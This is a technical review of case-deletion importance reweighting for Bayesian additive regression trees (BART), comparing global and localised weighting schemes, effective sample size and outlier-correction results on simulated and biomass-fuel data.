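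*Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* notes that, under mild conditions, this estimate converges to the mean under the posterior without observation $i$ as the number of draws grows. The original posterior must be able to produce every model that is possible without observation $i$. BART meets this requirement because a tree with enough observations in each leaf without observation $i$ also has enough with it.

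Suppose four draws have a noise level of 1 and give the suspect observation's leaf the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The suspect response is 5.

| Leaf value | Residual $e$ | Weight, $\exp(e^2/2)$ | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 96.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.1% |

Reweighting lowers the mean from 2.5 to 1.04. This is the right direction, since the high response had pulled the leaf value up, but the first draw has almost all the weight. The standard deviation across draws also falls, from 1.12 to 0.21. With the noise level fixed, removing an observation should make the leaf value less certain, so the narrower spread only reflects the shortage of usable draws.

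### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this shortage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_s w_s\right)^2}{\sum_s w_s^2}.$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one draw has all the weight. In the example it is 1.07. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives the formula for independent values with variance $v$ and fixed weights that don't depend on those values. Their weighted mean has variance $v/n_{\text{eff}}$, the same as an unweighted mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ values.

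For a leaf with fixed splits, a flat prior and a noise level of 1, the normal distribution gives the expected share of draws that remains. If the observation has residual $e$ and leverage $h$ below one half, then with many draws

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{N} \approx \frac{\sqrt{1-2h}}{1-h}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2h}{(1-h)(1-2h)}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of draws. A residual of 3 in a leaf of 100 observations leaves about 911 effective draws out of 1,000. In a leaf of 5, it leaves 23. Reweighting works best for observations that hardly need removing.

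Deleting several observations reduces the number of effective draws further. If two observations have independent weights, the fractions of draws that remain effective multiply, so two residuals of 3 in separate leaves of 5 observations would leave about half an effective draw out of 1,000. The formula for estimating effective sample size from actual draws never gives less than 1, so it can't show this. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, consider this a major defect because the true value is zero when the weighted estimate has infinite variance.

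They define the true effective sample size as $N$ times the variance of a plain mean of $N$ draws from the target distribution, divided by the variance of the weighted mean. This ratio depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same weights can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. The usual formula gives the same value for every quantity because its derivation drops a term linking the weights to the quantity's squared distance from its mean.

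That term is zero for a prediction unrelated to the weights, so the formula is reasonable far from the suspect observation, but close to it the formula can greatly overstate the number of effective draws. For a residual of 3 in a leaf of 5 observations, Owen's large-sample variance formula gives 3 effective draws for the leaf value, compared with 23 for an unrelated prediction, because the draws with the largest weights also lie far from the corrected mean. All these figures assume independent draws, but successive BART draws resemble each other, so the real numbers are lower.

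### Damage far from the observation

Suppose the four draws predict 7, 9, 8 and 8 at a distant input unrelated to the suspect observation. The plain mean is 8. Global reweighting changes it to 7.06, only because nearly all the weight goes to the draw with the lowest leaf value near the observation, and that draw happens to predict 7 here. The other three draws are equally good evidence about the distant input.

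With 1,000 draws, the damage is smaller but still serious. Suppose a distant leaf also holds 5 observations, which gives its value a posterior standard deviation of 0.45. The plain average then has a sampling error of about 0.014. Reweighting leaves 23 effective draws and raises the error to about 0.094, nearly seven times larger, even though this leaf had no distortion to correct. Near the observation, the same weights remove a distortion of 0.75 but leave a sampling error of about 0.29, which may be a worthwhile trade-off.

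Pratola and colleagues attribute the failure of global reweighting to BART's many parameters. A draw that fits poorly near the suspect observation may fit well elsewhere, but its weight applies to the whole draw. They think only an extremely large number of draws would solve the problem. Having more parameters increases the number of unrelated predictions that uneven weights make worse, but doesn't by itself make the weights more uneven, since they depend only on the fit at one input and on $\sigma$.

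### From one leaf to the union of leaves

Pratola and colleagues' remedy is to apply the weights only where the observation matters. They begin with a single tree. Let $L_s$ be the leaf that holds the suspect observation in draw $s$, and $n_s$ the number of training observations in that leaf. The weight for predicting at $x$ is

$$w_s(x) = \begin{cases} 1/f_s & \text{if } x \in L_s \text{ and } n_s - 1 \ge n_0,\\ 0 & \text{if } x \in L_s \text{ and } n_s - 1 < n_0,\\ 1 & \text{if } x \notin L_s. \end{cases}$$

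The leaf differs between draws, so the same input point can get the case-deletion weight in some draws and a weight of 1 in others. The software has to store the leaf's lower and upper bounds on every input variable for each draw.

In BART, a prediction input may share all, some or none of the leaves that hold the observation. The second scheme, called union, applies the case-deletion weight if the input shares at least one leaf with the observation. The density $f_s$ now uses the sum of all the trees, and the weight is zero if removing the observation would leave any tree's leaf too small, which happens easily with 200 trees. If each tree's leaf holding the observation had a one in 1,000 chance of being at the minimum size, independently of the others, about 18% of the draws would get zero weight.

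The union is usually so large that the scheme is hardly local. A tree without splits has one leaf covering the whole input space, so a single such tree in a draw extends the union everywhere. Under BART's prior, about ten of 200 trees would have no splits, and the chance that all 200 have at least one split is about 1 in 29,000. Trees with one split can also cover the whole space together. If the observation is at 0.5 on some input, one tree may put it in the leaf below 0.7 and another in the leaf above 0.3, and these leaves together include every point. For both simple test functions that Pratola and colleagues tried, the union covered the entire domain and the results matched global reweighting.

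### The intersection of leaves

The third scheme, int, uses the intersection of the leaves that hold the observation, which is a single leaf of the supertree. A draw's prediction at $x$ gets the case-deletion weight only if $x$ shares a leaf with the observation in every tree. The software can find this intersection without constructing the supertree by following the observation to its leaf in each tree and keeping the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound on each input across those leaves.

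The 2023 statement of this scheme misprints the leaf-size condition. It requires each leaf to hold at least $m$ observations after the removal, where $m$ is the number of trees. With 200 trees and the cubic example's 100 observations, no leaf could meet this condition, and every weight would be zero. The 2021 workshop version by Pratola and colleagues uses $n_0$ instead of $m$ and applies the condition to every tree. The 2023 proof also uses $n_0$. The condition refers to the leaves of the original trees. Applying it to the supertree leaf would also rule out nearly every draw, since that leaf often holds only one observation.

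The intersection can be tiny. With five inputs, the trees with a single split make about 22 splits per input. As a rough guide, if these were the only splits and were spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the intersection around an observation in the middle of the space would be about 0.09 wide on each input and cover about five millionths of the total volume.

A prediction point that differs from the observation by 0.05 in one input variable would lie in the intersection in about 32% of draws. If it differed by 0.05 in all five, that would fall to 0.4%. Yet a point just across one split still shares 199 of the 200 leaves with the observation, so its prediction is distorted almost as much. Pratola and colleagues describe the scheme as over-localised.

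### The union of intersections and a fixed distance

The fourth scheme, union-int, combines the intersections from all the draws into one region. Every draw gets its case-deletion weight inside this region and a weight of 1 outside it. Pratola and colleagues introduce this as a practical simplification, because a separate region for each draw makes prediction slower and takes more memory. The time saved may be modest, since checking a box with five inputs takes at most ten comparisons, whereas a prediction has to pass through 200 trees.

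More importantly, the region is much larger as a result. Under the same rough assumptions, and with 1,000 independent draws, a point that differs from the observation by 0.05 on all five inputs would have about a 97% chance of falling in at least one draw's intersection. Within the region, union-int is identical to global reweighting, so it is also exact with unlimited draws and unstable with few.

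Pratola and colleagues describe the region as a hyperrectangle, or box. With one input, the union of the draws' intervals is a single interval because each contains the observation. With more inputs, a union of boxes usually has a more complicated shape. Suppose one draw gives a box from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first input and 0.1 to 0.9 on the second, and another draw swaps these ranges. Their union is a cross with an area of 0.28, while the smallest box around it has an area of 0.64. The point (0.2, 0.2) is inside the enclosing box but in neither draw's region. The software must either store all the boxes or use a larger region than the definition implies.

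The region also depends on how long the sampler runs. Under the rough assumptions above, it would extend about 0.27 from the observation along one input with 1,000 draws, and about 0.34 with 10,000. In theory it eventually fills the whole space, because draws with hardly any splits have nonzero posterior probability.

The last scheme ignores the trees and reweights everything within a distance $\delta$ of the observation. The printed definition limits the difference on each input separately, so the region is a box with sides of $2\delta$. The scheme's name, $\ell_1$, suggests a limit on the sum of the differences across inputs instead, which in five dimensions would give a region with 1/120 of the volume. Using one $\delta$ for every input also assumes that the inputs have comparable scales. Pratola and colleagues consider the scheme impractical because finding a good $\delta$ is itself a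 computationally demanding optimisation.

The table shows how many numbers each scheme needs to describe its region for one removed observation, assuming five inputs, 200 trees (except in the one-tree scheme) and 1,000 draws. Every scheme also needs one weight per draw.

| Scheme | Where a draw gets its case-deletion weight | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Everywhere | 0 |
| One tree | In the leaf that holds the observation | 10,000 |
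| Union | In any tree's leaf that holds it | 2,000,000 |
| Intersection | Where all those leaves overlap | 10,000 |
| Union of intersections | In any draw's intersection | 10 for the enclosing box, 10,000 for the exact shape |
| Fixed distance | Within $\delta$ on every input | 1, plus the observation's inputs |

Software that keeps the trees can recover the leaves instead of storing them separately. The trees take up space, so OpenBT, Pratola's software for Bayesian tree models, saves fitted models in compressed form. Global reweighting and the fixed-distance scheme don't need leaf bounds. For each draw, they need the noise level and the predictions at the suspect observation and at the inputs of interest. They also need the size of the smallest leaf that holds the observation, to show whether the draw's weight is zero.

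### Mixing two scales of weight

In the one-tree, union and intersection schemes, an input can get a weight of $1/f_s$ in some draws and 1 in others. These weights are not on the same scale, because $f_s$ is a density and its value depends on the units of the response. Changing the units therefore changes the relative weights of the draws. Global reweighting avoids this because every weight contains the same scale factor, which cancels.

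In the four-draw example, suppose an input shares the observation's leaf in the first two draws but not in the last two. If the responses are in grams, the weights are 7,472, 226, 1 and 1, and the last two draws have 0.03% of the total weight. If the responses are in kilograms, the weights are 7.47, 0.23, 1 and 1, and the last two draws have 21%. The corrected prediction therefore depends on the unit of measurement.

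Multiplying $1/f_s$ by the CPO solves this, because the product has no units and averages 1 across the full posterior. In the example, dividing each $1/f_s$ weight by the average of $1/f_s$ over all four draws gives weights of 3.87, 0.12, 1 and 1, so the last two draws have 33% of the total weight whatever the unit. Pratola and colleagues define the weight only up to a constant in the first two schemes and as exactly $1/f_s$ in the intersection scheme, but they don't set the constant to match the weight of 1 used elsewhere. In their single-tree simulations, the one-tree scheme predicted worse over the whole input space than global reweighting, and mismatched scales could be one reason. Union-int and the fixed-distance scheme avoid the problem because all draws have the same kind of weight at any given input.

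### Is a weight of 1 correct elsewhere?

Removing the observation changes the expected value of a prediction $g$ by exactly

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, g)}{\mathbb E[w]},$$

where the covariance and the mean are over the full posterior. Giving every draw a weight of 1 sets this change to zero. That is correct only if the prediction and the case-deletion weight are uncorrelated.

In one tree with fixed splits and a fixed noise level, the leaf values are independent in the posterior because they are independent in the prior and each response depends on only one of them. An observation in one leaf therefore provides no information about the value of another.

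But BART samples the splits as well, and the observation affects how often each tree appears. Suppose two trees are equally probable given all the data. Given only the other observations, the suspect response has a density of 0.2 under the first tree and 0.05 under the second. Removing the response divides each tree's probability by its density, so after normalizing, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. If the trees predict 10 and 12 at a distant input, the prediction there should rise from 11 to 11.6. Giving both trees a weight of 1 because the observation has no effect on the distant leaf within either tree would leave the prediction at 11.

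Pratola and colleagues' proof for one tree leaves out this effect. When they average over everything except the leaf of interest, its path from the root and the noise level, they drop the probability of the data outside that leaf as if it were constant, but it depends on both the path and the noise level. The omission doesn't matter for a leaf that holds the suspect observation, because the dropped factor is the same with and without that observation. For any other leaf, the correct weight is one over the density of the suspect response given the path, the noise level and the remaining data outside the leaf. This weight is constant only if the path and the noise level don't affect how well the model predicts that response.

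The noise level matters most for uncertainty. With 100 observations and a true noise level of 1, one residual of 5 raises the estimate of $\sigma$ to about 1.11. Removing the observation should narrow the intervals for new responses throughout the input space. Local reweighting narrows them only inside its region, so the intervals elsewhere stay about 11% too wide. With 500 observations, they would be about 2% too wide.

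In a sum of trees, removing an observation can also change predictions at points that share no leaf with it, even if every split and the noise level are fixed. Suppose one tree splits on $x_1$ and another on $x_2$, with five observations in each of the four combinations of low and high values. Ignoring the prior, removing an observation with a residual of 5 from the low-low cell lowers the prediction there by 0.88 and raises it in the high-high cell by 0.29, though the cells share no leaf. The trees fit the data jointly, so changing a leaf value in one tree changes the residuals that the other fits. Even the union scheme would give the high-high cell a weight of 1 and miss this change.

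Some draws become impossible after removing the observation, which is another source of error. Global reweighting drops these draws everywhere, while the local schemes drop them inside the region and count them fully outside it.

Local reweighting thus gives up part of the correction in exchange for more usable draws. A rough calculation shows when that pays. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the weight and the prediction at some input. If $\rho$ is small, a weight of 1 gives a smaller expected squared error, relative to the exact answer for the reduced data, whenever

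$$|\rho| < \frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

With 1,000 independent draws the threshold is about 0.03, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. The correlation may well be that small far from the observation. But a longer run makes global reweighting preferable at more inputs, so no fixed region is best for every number of draws. The union-int region correctly grows with the length of the run, although its definition does not tie it to this threshold.

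### No single corrected posterior

Global reweighting produces one corrected posterior because each draw keeps the same weight for every calculation. Local schemes can give a draw different weights at different inputs. Each corrected prediction may be reasonable on its own, but together the predictions may not correspond to any single distribution over models.

Suppose the four draws predict 1, 2, 3 and 4 at an input inside the region, and 3, 4, 5 and 6 at an input outside it. The difference is 2 in every draw. Global reweighting gives means of 1.04 and 3.04, which preserve this difference. Local reweighting gives 1.04 and 4.5, which increase it to 3.46. The outside prediction here depends strongly on the weight, so a weight of 1 is a poor choice there. A smaller mismatch can occur whenever a prediction inside the region is compared with one outside it.

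Estimating a treatment effect can involve such a comparison. An analyst may subtract a person's predicted outcome without treatment from their predicted outcome with it. If the suspect observation was treated, the region may contain the person's input with treatment but not the one without. The subtraction would then combine two differently weighted sets of draws.

An average over many inputs has a similar difficulty. Its mean is easy to calculate as the average of the corrected predictions, but its uncertainty depends on how those predictions vary together, which requires each draw to have one weight shared by all the inputs. Under union-int, draws have such a weight only when the inputs are all inside the region or all outside it. The intersection scheme can fail even for two nearby inputs, because a draw's region may contain only one of them.

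Variable importance describes the whole model, so local weights are hard to apply to it. OpenBT's standard measure is the proportion of splitting rules that use each variable, counted over whole trees. Its more accurate alternative, the Sobol' indices, divides the variation in predictions across the input space among the variables. A local scheme provides no weight for a draw's split counts, and it provides several weights for the same draw when computing Sobol' indices. Global weights could be used consistently for both measures but would leave few effective draws. Pratola and colleagues expect efficient weights for variable importance to be hard to derive and suggest that an empirical method, perhaps modelled on the fixed-distance scheme, may be more practical.

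## How well detection and correction worked in tests

Pratola and colleagues tested their diagnostics and weighting schemes on two simple functions, a larger simulation and a data set on biomass fuels. The results differ somewhat between versions of their paper. In a March 2022 draft, they tested Cook's distance, the divergence and the shortcut that takes the absolute value of the average log density, and in the 2023 version they added the CPO. All errors below are root mean squared errors.

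### Two simple functions

One test used the cubic curve with 100 observations and two planted outliers, at the middle and the edge of the input range. The other used the Branin function, a standard two-input test surface with steep slopes near some edges. With $u = 15x_1 - 5$ and $v = 15x_2$, the code in OpenBT's *Examples* defines it as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{51.95}\left[\Big(v - \frac{5.1u^2}{4\pi^2} + \frac{5u}{\pi} - 6\Big)^2 + \Big(10 - \frac{10}{8\pi}\Big)\cos u - 44.81\right].$$

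The 2022 draft misprints this formula without the two squares, which would turn the surface into something close to a tilted plane. The Branin data had 500 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Pratola and colleagues planted one outlier at the centre of the square and one at the corner (0, 1), each three noise standard deviations off the surface. They fitted BART with 200 trees and a minimum leaf size of 5, and also ran the diagnostics on clean versions of both data sets. These are the draft's results:

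| Measure | Clean data | Cubic with outliers | Branin with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's distance, mean over trees | No false alarms | Found both | Found the corner point; the centre point barely stood out |
| Cook's distance, maximum over trees | False alarms | Found both, with false alarms | Found the corner point, missed the centre point, false alarms |
| Divergence | False alarms | Found both, with false alarms | Performed fairly well, with false alarms |
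| Absolute average log density | No false alarms | Found both | Found both, with no false alarms |

The divergence was bound to raise false alarms because its cut-offs here were quantiles of its own values. The last two measures also gave infinite values to some observations, including eight in the clean Branin data. The table doesn't count these as false alarms.

The planted outliers were not very unusual. In 500 clean observations with normal noise, there is a 74% chance that at least one lies more than three standard deviations from the true surface. If a diagnostic flags only the two planted points, that may therefore be partly due to the particular data set. The shortcut's success also depends on the cut-off, because at this noise level its printed formula puts even a perfectly fitted response above the $2\sigma$ cut-off, though not above the $3\sigma$ one.

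For the cubic, Pratola and colleagues compared the corrected curves by eye, using 10,000 posterior draws. Global reweighting visibly damaged the fit away from the outliers. The intersection scheme corrected the fit near them and left the rest almost unchanged, and the union of intersections did slightly better. The Branin errors followed the same pattern:

| | Baseline | Global | Union | Intersection | Union of intersections |
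|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 0.0430 | 0.0786 | 0.0786 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| New inputs | 0.1085 | 0.1220 | 0.1220 | 0.1059 | 0.1052 |

Global reweighting raised the error by 83% at the training inputs and 12% at new ones. The benefit of the local schemes is harder to judge because the draft describes the baseline as the baseline BART fit but labels it "oracle", which elsewhere means a refit without the outliers. If the baseline is the original fit, the union of intersections reduced the error at new inputs by 3%. If it is the refit, the reweighted fit can have had a lower error only by luck or through a side effect of the weighting, because reweighting is meant to reproduce the refit.

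### The Friedman simulation

The main simulation used the Friedman function, a standard test with five inputs between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

The noise had a standard deviation of 1. One observation, at the exact centre of the input space, had its response shifted by 5. Pratola and colleagues used data sets of 100 and 500 observations, with either one tree or 200, and also tried 50 observations with one tree. They repeated each setting 100 times with new data, each time measuring the error at 5,000 new points across the whole input space and at 5,000 within 0.1 of the centre in every dimension.

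They chose the size of the shift by asking what residual, in units of $\sigma$, would give an observation in a leaf of $n_*$ observations the same Cook's distance as a residual of $2\sigma$ in a leaf of 5:

$$k = 2\sqrt{\frac{5}{16} \times \frac{(n_*-1)^2}{n_*}}.$$

They expected leaves of about 6 to 60 observations, which gives values of $k$ from 2.3 to 8.5. They chose $k = 5$, which matches a leaf of about 22 observations. With 500 observations in the data, they expected larger leaves, where the planted point would be less influential than the benchmark.

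In the 2023 version's tests with 200 trees, the CPO identified the planted point in every run, the divergence in 70% to 100% of runs, and Cook's distance in only about 5%. If the software averages Cook's distance over the trees, a low rate is expected, because large leaves dilute that average.

With one tree, no measure found the planted point more than 45% of the time, probably because a single tree fits this function badly. With 100 observations, its error over the whole space was 3.34 in the draft, more than three times the noise. The model treats much of that misfit as noise, so a response shifted by 5 no longer stands out.

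The 2023 version gives these errors near the planted point for 200 trees and 100 observations:

| Treatment of the planted point | Error near it |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.77 |
| Union of intersections, with the CPO choosing what to remove | 1.53 |
| Union of intersections, with the planted point known | 1.28 |
| Refit without the planted point | 1.01 |

Reweighting achieves 64% of the improvement from refitting when the analyst knows which observation is bad, and 32% when the analyst uses the CPO to find it. The CPO flagged the planted point in every run, so the drop must come from reweighting for other observations that it flagged wrongly.

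Such a large loss of effective draws is plausible because case-deletion weights multiply. In 100 clean observations with normal noise, four or five should lie beyond $2\sigma$. By the earlier one-leaf formula, removing one observation with a residual of $2\sigma$ and a leverage of 0.2 leaves about 18% of the draws effective. Removing four such observations with independent weights leaves about 0.1%, before the planted point's own weight is applied. Raising the cut-off would reduce this loss. A planted shift of $5\sigma$ is large enough to allow a higher cut-off, but smaller outliers would be easier to miss.

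The draft compares all the schemes when the planted point is known. These are its errors with 200 trees:

| Scheme | Near the point, $n=100$ | Near the point, $n=500$ | Whole space, $n=100$ | Whole space, $n=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Refit without the point | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| Global | 1.29 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.77 |
| Union | 1.29 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.77 |
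| Intersection | 1.76 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Union of intersections | 1.30 | 0.64 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Fixed distance of 0.09 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

Global reweighting and the union of intersections did equally well near the planted point, but global reweighting raised the error over the whole space by 10% to 17%, while the union of intersections left it unchanged. The intersection scheme corrected almost nothing, perhaps because 200 trees make the intersection tiny in five dimensions.

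The fixed-distance result also helps to settle how Pratola and colleagues defined that region. A box reaching 0.09 from the centre on every input covers 59% of the nearby test region, enough to explain the fall in error from 1.77 to 1.45. A limit of 0.09 on the sum of the differences would cover only about 0.5%, too little to change the error much. They must therefore have used the box, despite the name $\ell_1$.

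The planted point would barely change an ordinary test score. With 500 observations, it raised the error nearby by a third but left the error over the whole space at 0.66. The nearby region makes up only 0.03% of the space, so if the inputs are spread evenly, the region will usually contain no training observation except the planted one.

With 100 observations, however, refitting reduced the error over the whole space from 1.54 to 1.48. The nearby region is far too small to account for that, so the planted point must also have affected predictions further away. None of the local schemes achieved this improvement, because they don't change distant predictions.

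### Where correction made predictions worse

Combining global reweighting with automatic detection did the most damage. In the 2023 version, with 200 trees and 100 observations, using the CPO to choose which observations to remove raised the error over the whole space from 1.55 to 2.09. In the draft, removing only the planted point raised it to 1.70, so most of the damage probably came from removing observations flagged by mistake.

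Local schemes can also increase error. With one tree and 50 observations, the union of intersections raised the error near the planted point from 2.39 to 2.76 in the 2023 version. In the draft, the error rose similarly, from 2.53 to 2.78, when the shortcut chose the observations, but fell to 2.26 when the planted point was known. A single tree has large leaves, and the union of those leaves over thousands of draws can cover most of the space. The union of intersections is then hardly local, and its errors in the draft nearly matched those of global reweighting.

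One single-tree result doesn't fit the idea that reweighting works by removing the planted point's effect. With 100 observations, the one-tree scheme reduced the nearby error from 3.03 to 2.71 when the point was known, but to 2.57 when Cook's distance was used to choose what to remove. Yet judging by the 2023 detection rates, Cook's distance missed the point in most runs. Some of the improvement must have another cause, and it came with a rise in the error over the whole space from 3.34 to 3.99.

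Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The draft gives no standard errors, and the column of its whole-space results for 200 trees, 100 observations and the shortcut is a copy of the nearby results. The uncorrected single-tree error with 50 observations also changed from 2.53 to 2.39 between versions. If the design stayed the same, an average over 100 runs can vary by more than many of the differences between schemes.

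The Friedman simulation placed the outlier at the centre in every run, so it doesn't show how well reweighting corrects for outliers at an edge, which are more influential. It also didn't include groups of outliers that mask each other.

### Biomass fuels

The real data describe 536 biomass fuels, such as wood waste and nut shells. The inputs are the percentages of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur, and the response is the heat released by burning a kilogram, in megajoules. Measuring this heat directly is slow and expensive, so a good prediction is useful. The data come already split into 456 training samples and 80 test samples. In the draft, Pratola and colleagues used 50 trees and a minimum leaf size of 10.

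In the 2023 version, 17 training samples were flagged. Local reweighting reduced the test error from 1.49 to 1.17, or by 21%. Refitting without the flagged samples reduced it to 1.08, so reweighting achieved 78% of the improvement from refitting.

The errors in the same comparison were different in the two earlier versions, the 2021 workshop paper and the 2022 draft: 1.22 without correction, 1.06 with reweighting and 0.98 with refitting. The uncorrected error rose by 0.27 between versions, more than the 0.16 by which reweighting reduced the error in the earlier ones. Different settings or variation between sampler runs could explain the rise. Refitting did best in both sets of results, and Pratola and colleagues recommended it in the workshop paper whenever it is feasible.

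The earlier versions also report that global reweighting barely changed the test error, at 1.21, and raised the training error from 0.63 to 0.76. The intersection scheme reduced the test error to 1.11, although it had done almost nothing in the Friedman simulation. With 50 trees instead of 200, there are fewer splits to narrow the intersection.

The workshop paper breaks the test errors down by heat content. The last two columns are for models from the 2014 study that supplied the data: a formula found by genetic programming, which evolves equations to fit the data, and a small neural network.

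| Heat content (MJ/kg) | Test samples | No correction | Union of intersections | Refit | Genetic programming | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 5 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| 16–25 | 70 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 25–36 | 5 | 2.80 | 2.07 | 1.01 | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| All | 80 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Only five test samples are in the top range, but they account for 62% of the total reduction in squared error from reweighting and 79% of the reduction from refitting, calculated by multiplying each squared error by the number of samples. One bad prediction could explain much of this reduction, since an error of 6.3 on a single sample and perfect predictions for the other four would also give the uncorrected error of 2.80.

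For the 70 samples in the middle range, the improvement was small, from 0.95 to 0.89. Reweighting did slightly better than refitting there, probably by chance. The neural network beat the reweighted BART model in all three ranges.

In the draft, Pratola and colleagues flagged 18 samples with a $2\sigma$ cut-off, but nobody knows whether these are errors. About 21 of 456 clean observations with normal noise should fall beyond that limit, so the count alone is not evidence of bad data. The 18 exclude another 17 samples that had infinite values, most of them in sparse regions or near the limits of the inputs.

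The lower test error suggests that the flagged samples were hurting predictions for these 80 fuels. Those samples could still be correct measurements of unusual fuels that the model describes badly. The version of the data distributed by tidymodels, a collection of R packages, includes the name of each fuel, so an analyst could trace the flagged samples and check their sources. Repeating the comparison over many random splits would show how much the improvement depends on the five samples in the top range.

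### Independent evidence and software

No other team appears to have repeated these experiments or tested the weighting schemes on other data. However, *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) independently supports the claim that outliers can distort BART. It reports a simulation with Cauchy noise, which produces occasional enormous errors. Some test responses were as low as −700. BART's uncertainty bands were very narrow and missed many of the true values, with either five or 20 inputs.

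*StochTree* (2025), a paper on a BART software package, also warns that BART may treat an extremely large error as signal and distort the fit. Both papers concern noise with many extreme values, and neither tests whether reweighting can correct the distortion.

Analysts who want to try the method will probably have to program it themselves. The supplementary files of the 2023 paper include example code for reproducing its figures. The documentation for Pratola's software, OpenBT, lists regression, model mixing, sensitivity analysis and multiobjective optimisation among its uses, but does not mention influence diagnostics. Its published examples show how to fit a model, make predictions and measure each input's importance, but not how to compute a CPO or reweight draws. OpenBT (2026) is now at version 1.2.0, which merges two earlier projects and modernises the Python package, but the R interface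 has not yet moved to the merged project.

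## When the reweighted predictions can be trusted

Reweighting can only use draws the sampler has already produced. Removing an influential observation moves the posterior, and the further it moves, the fewer existing draws lie near its new centre. In a leaf with a noise level of 1 and a flat prior, removing an observation with residual $e$ and leverage $h$ moves the average leaf value by $eh/(1-h)$, while the draws have a standard deviation of $\sqrt h$. The last column gives how many of 1,000 draws should lie beyond the new average.

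| Leaf size | Residual | Move, in standard deviations of the draws | Draws beyond the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.30 | 381 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.68 | 47 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.80 | 3 |

In the last row, a good correction would depend on a few draws. A weighted average can't be more extreme than the most extreme draw, so a failed correction will usually be too small.

The standard formula can understate the sampling error when one draw has most of the weight. For weights $\tilde w_s$ that add up to 1, the formula is $\sqrt{\sum_s \tilde w_s^2 (g_s - \hat g)^2}$. In the earlier example with four draws, one draw had 97% of the weight, and the formula gives an error of 0.045 for the corrected mean of 1.04. The error is this small only because the corrected mean is almost equal to that draw's value.

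### When the weights have a finite variance

The usual theory says that the error of a weighted average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. It requires the weights to have a finite variance. In the one-leaf example, a draw with leaf value $\mu$ has weight $\exp((y_i-\mu)^2/2)$, and the posterior density of $\mu$ is proportional to $\exp(-n(\mu-\bar y)^2/2)$. The average of the weight raised to the power $r$ is therefore proportional to

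$$\int \exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{2}(y_i-\mu)^2 - \frac{n}{2}(\mu-\bar y)^2\Big)\,d\mu .$$

For large $\mu$ the exponent behaves like $(r-n)\mu^2/2$, so the integral is finite only if $n$ exceeds $r$. The weights therefore have a finite mean if the leaf holds more than one observation and a finite variance if it holds more than two. The residual affects the size of the variance but not whether it is finite. For a sum of fixed trees with known noise, by the same calculation, the variance is finite only if the leverage is below 1/2.

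When the noise level is unknown, the residual matters too, because the weight $\sigma\exp(e^2/2\sigma^2)$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia give the exact conditions for linear regression in *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators*. With $N$ observations, $p$ coefficients and a vague prior, the weights for removing observation $i$ have a finite variance if

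$$h_{ii} < \frac12, \qquad N > p + 2, \qquad \text{RSS} > \frac{2e_i^2}{1-2h_{ii}},$$

where RSS is the residual sum of squares from the least-squares fit to all the data. If the leverage is above 1/2 or the RSS is below its limit, the variance is infinite.

A single tree with fixed splits is a linear regression on its leaves, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose the suspect observation is in a leaf of five and its response lies a distance $d$ from the mean of the other four. Its leverage is 1/5 and its residual is $0.8d$. The third condition then becomes

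$$\text{RSS}_{-i} > \tfrac{4}{3}\,d^2,$$

where $\text{RSS}_{-i}$ is the residual sum of squares of all the other observations, in every leaf, after a fit without the suspect. For a leaf of $n$ observations, the factor is $(n-1)/(n-2)$.

The factor of 1.33 comes from the limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, where the variance is infinite if some leaf value makes the suspect's squared residual larger than the other squared residuals combined. The worst leaf value lies $d/3$ beyond the mean of the other four, on the side away from the suspect. There the suspect's squared residual is $\frac{16}{9}d^2$, and the other four squared residuals total $\frac49 d^2$ more than their sum of squares about their mean. The variance is therefore infinite if the difference, $\frac43 d^2$, exceeds that sum of squares.

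This condition is easy to meet in a data set of moderate size. With 100 observations, a noise level of 1 and a tree with four leaves, $\text{RSS}_{-i}$ is about 95, so the suspect observation can lie up to 8.4 noise standard deviations from its neighbours. With 500 observations, the limit is about 19. Even observations in distant leaves help, because they keep $\sigma$ away from zero. A misplaced decimal point could still put an observation beyond either limit.

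At BART's default minimum leaf size, the smallest leaf that can lose an observation holds six, and its factor is 1.25. BART's prior on the noise variance adds $\nu\lambda$ to the left side of the condition, which makes the condition slightly easier to meet.

Epifani and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with 11 measurements of the speed of a chemical reaction. They fitted a curve that is linear once one of its parameters is known. The measurement at the highest concentration has leverage just above 1/2 for some values of that parameter, so its weights have infinite variance. One measurement at the lowest concentration has low leverage but fails the residual condition. The other nine measurements meet all the conditions.

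Removing several observations at once makes the leverage condition stricter. For $m$ observations in the same leaf, the condition requires the leaf to hold more than $2m$ observations in total, so a leaf of five meets it for two outliers but not for three. In a regression on 95 mammal species, Epifani and colleagues randomly split the data into five groups of 19, repeating this 10,000 times. In 659 of the splits, removing at least one group gave weights with infinite variance.

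### From fixed trees to BART

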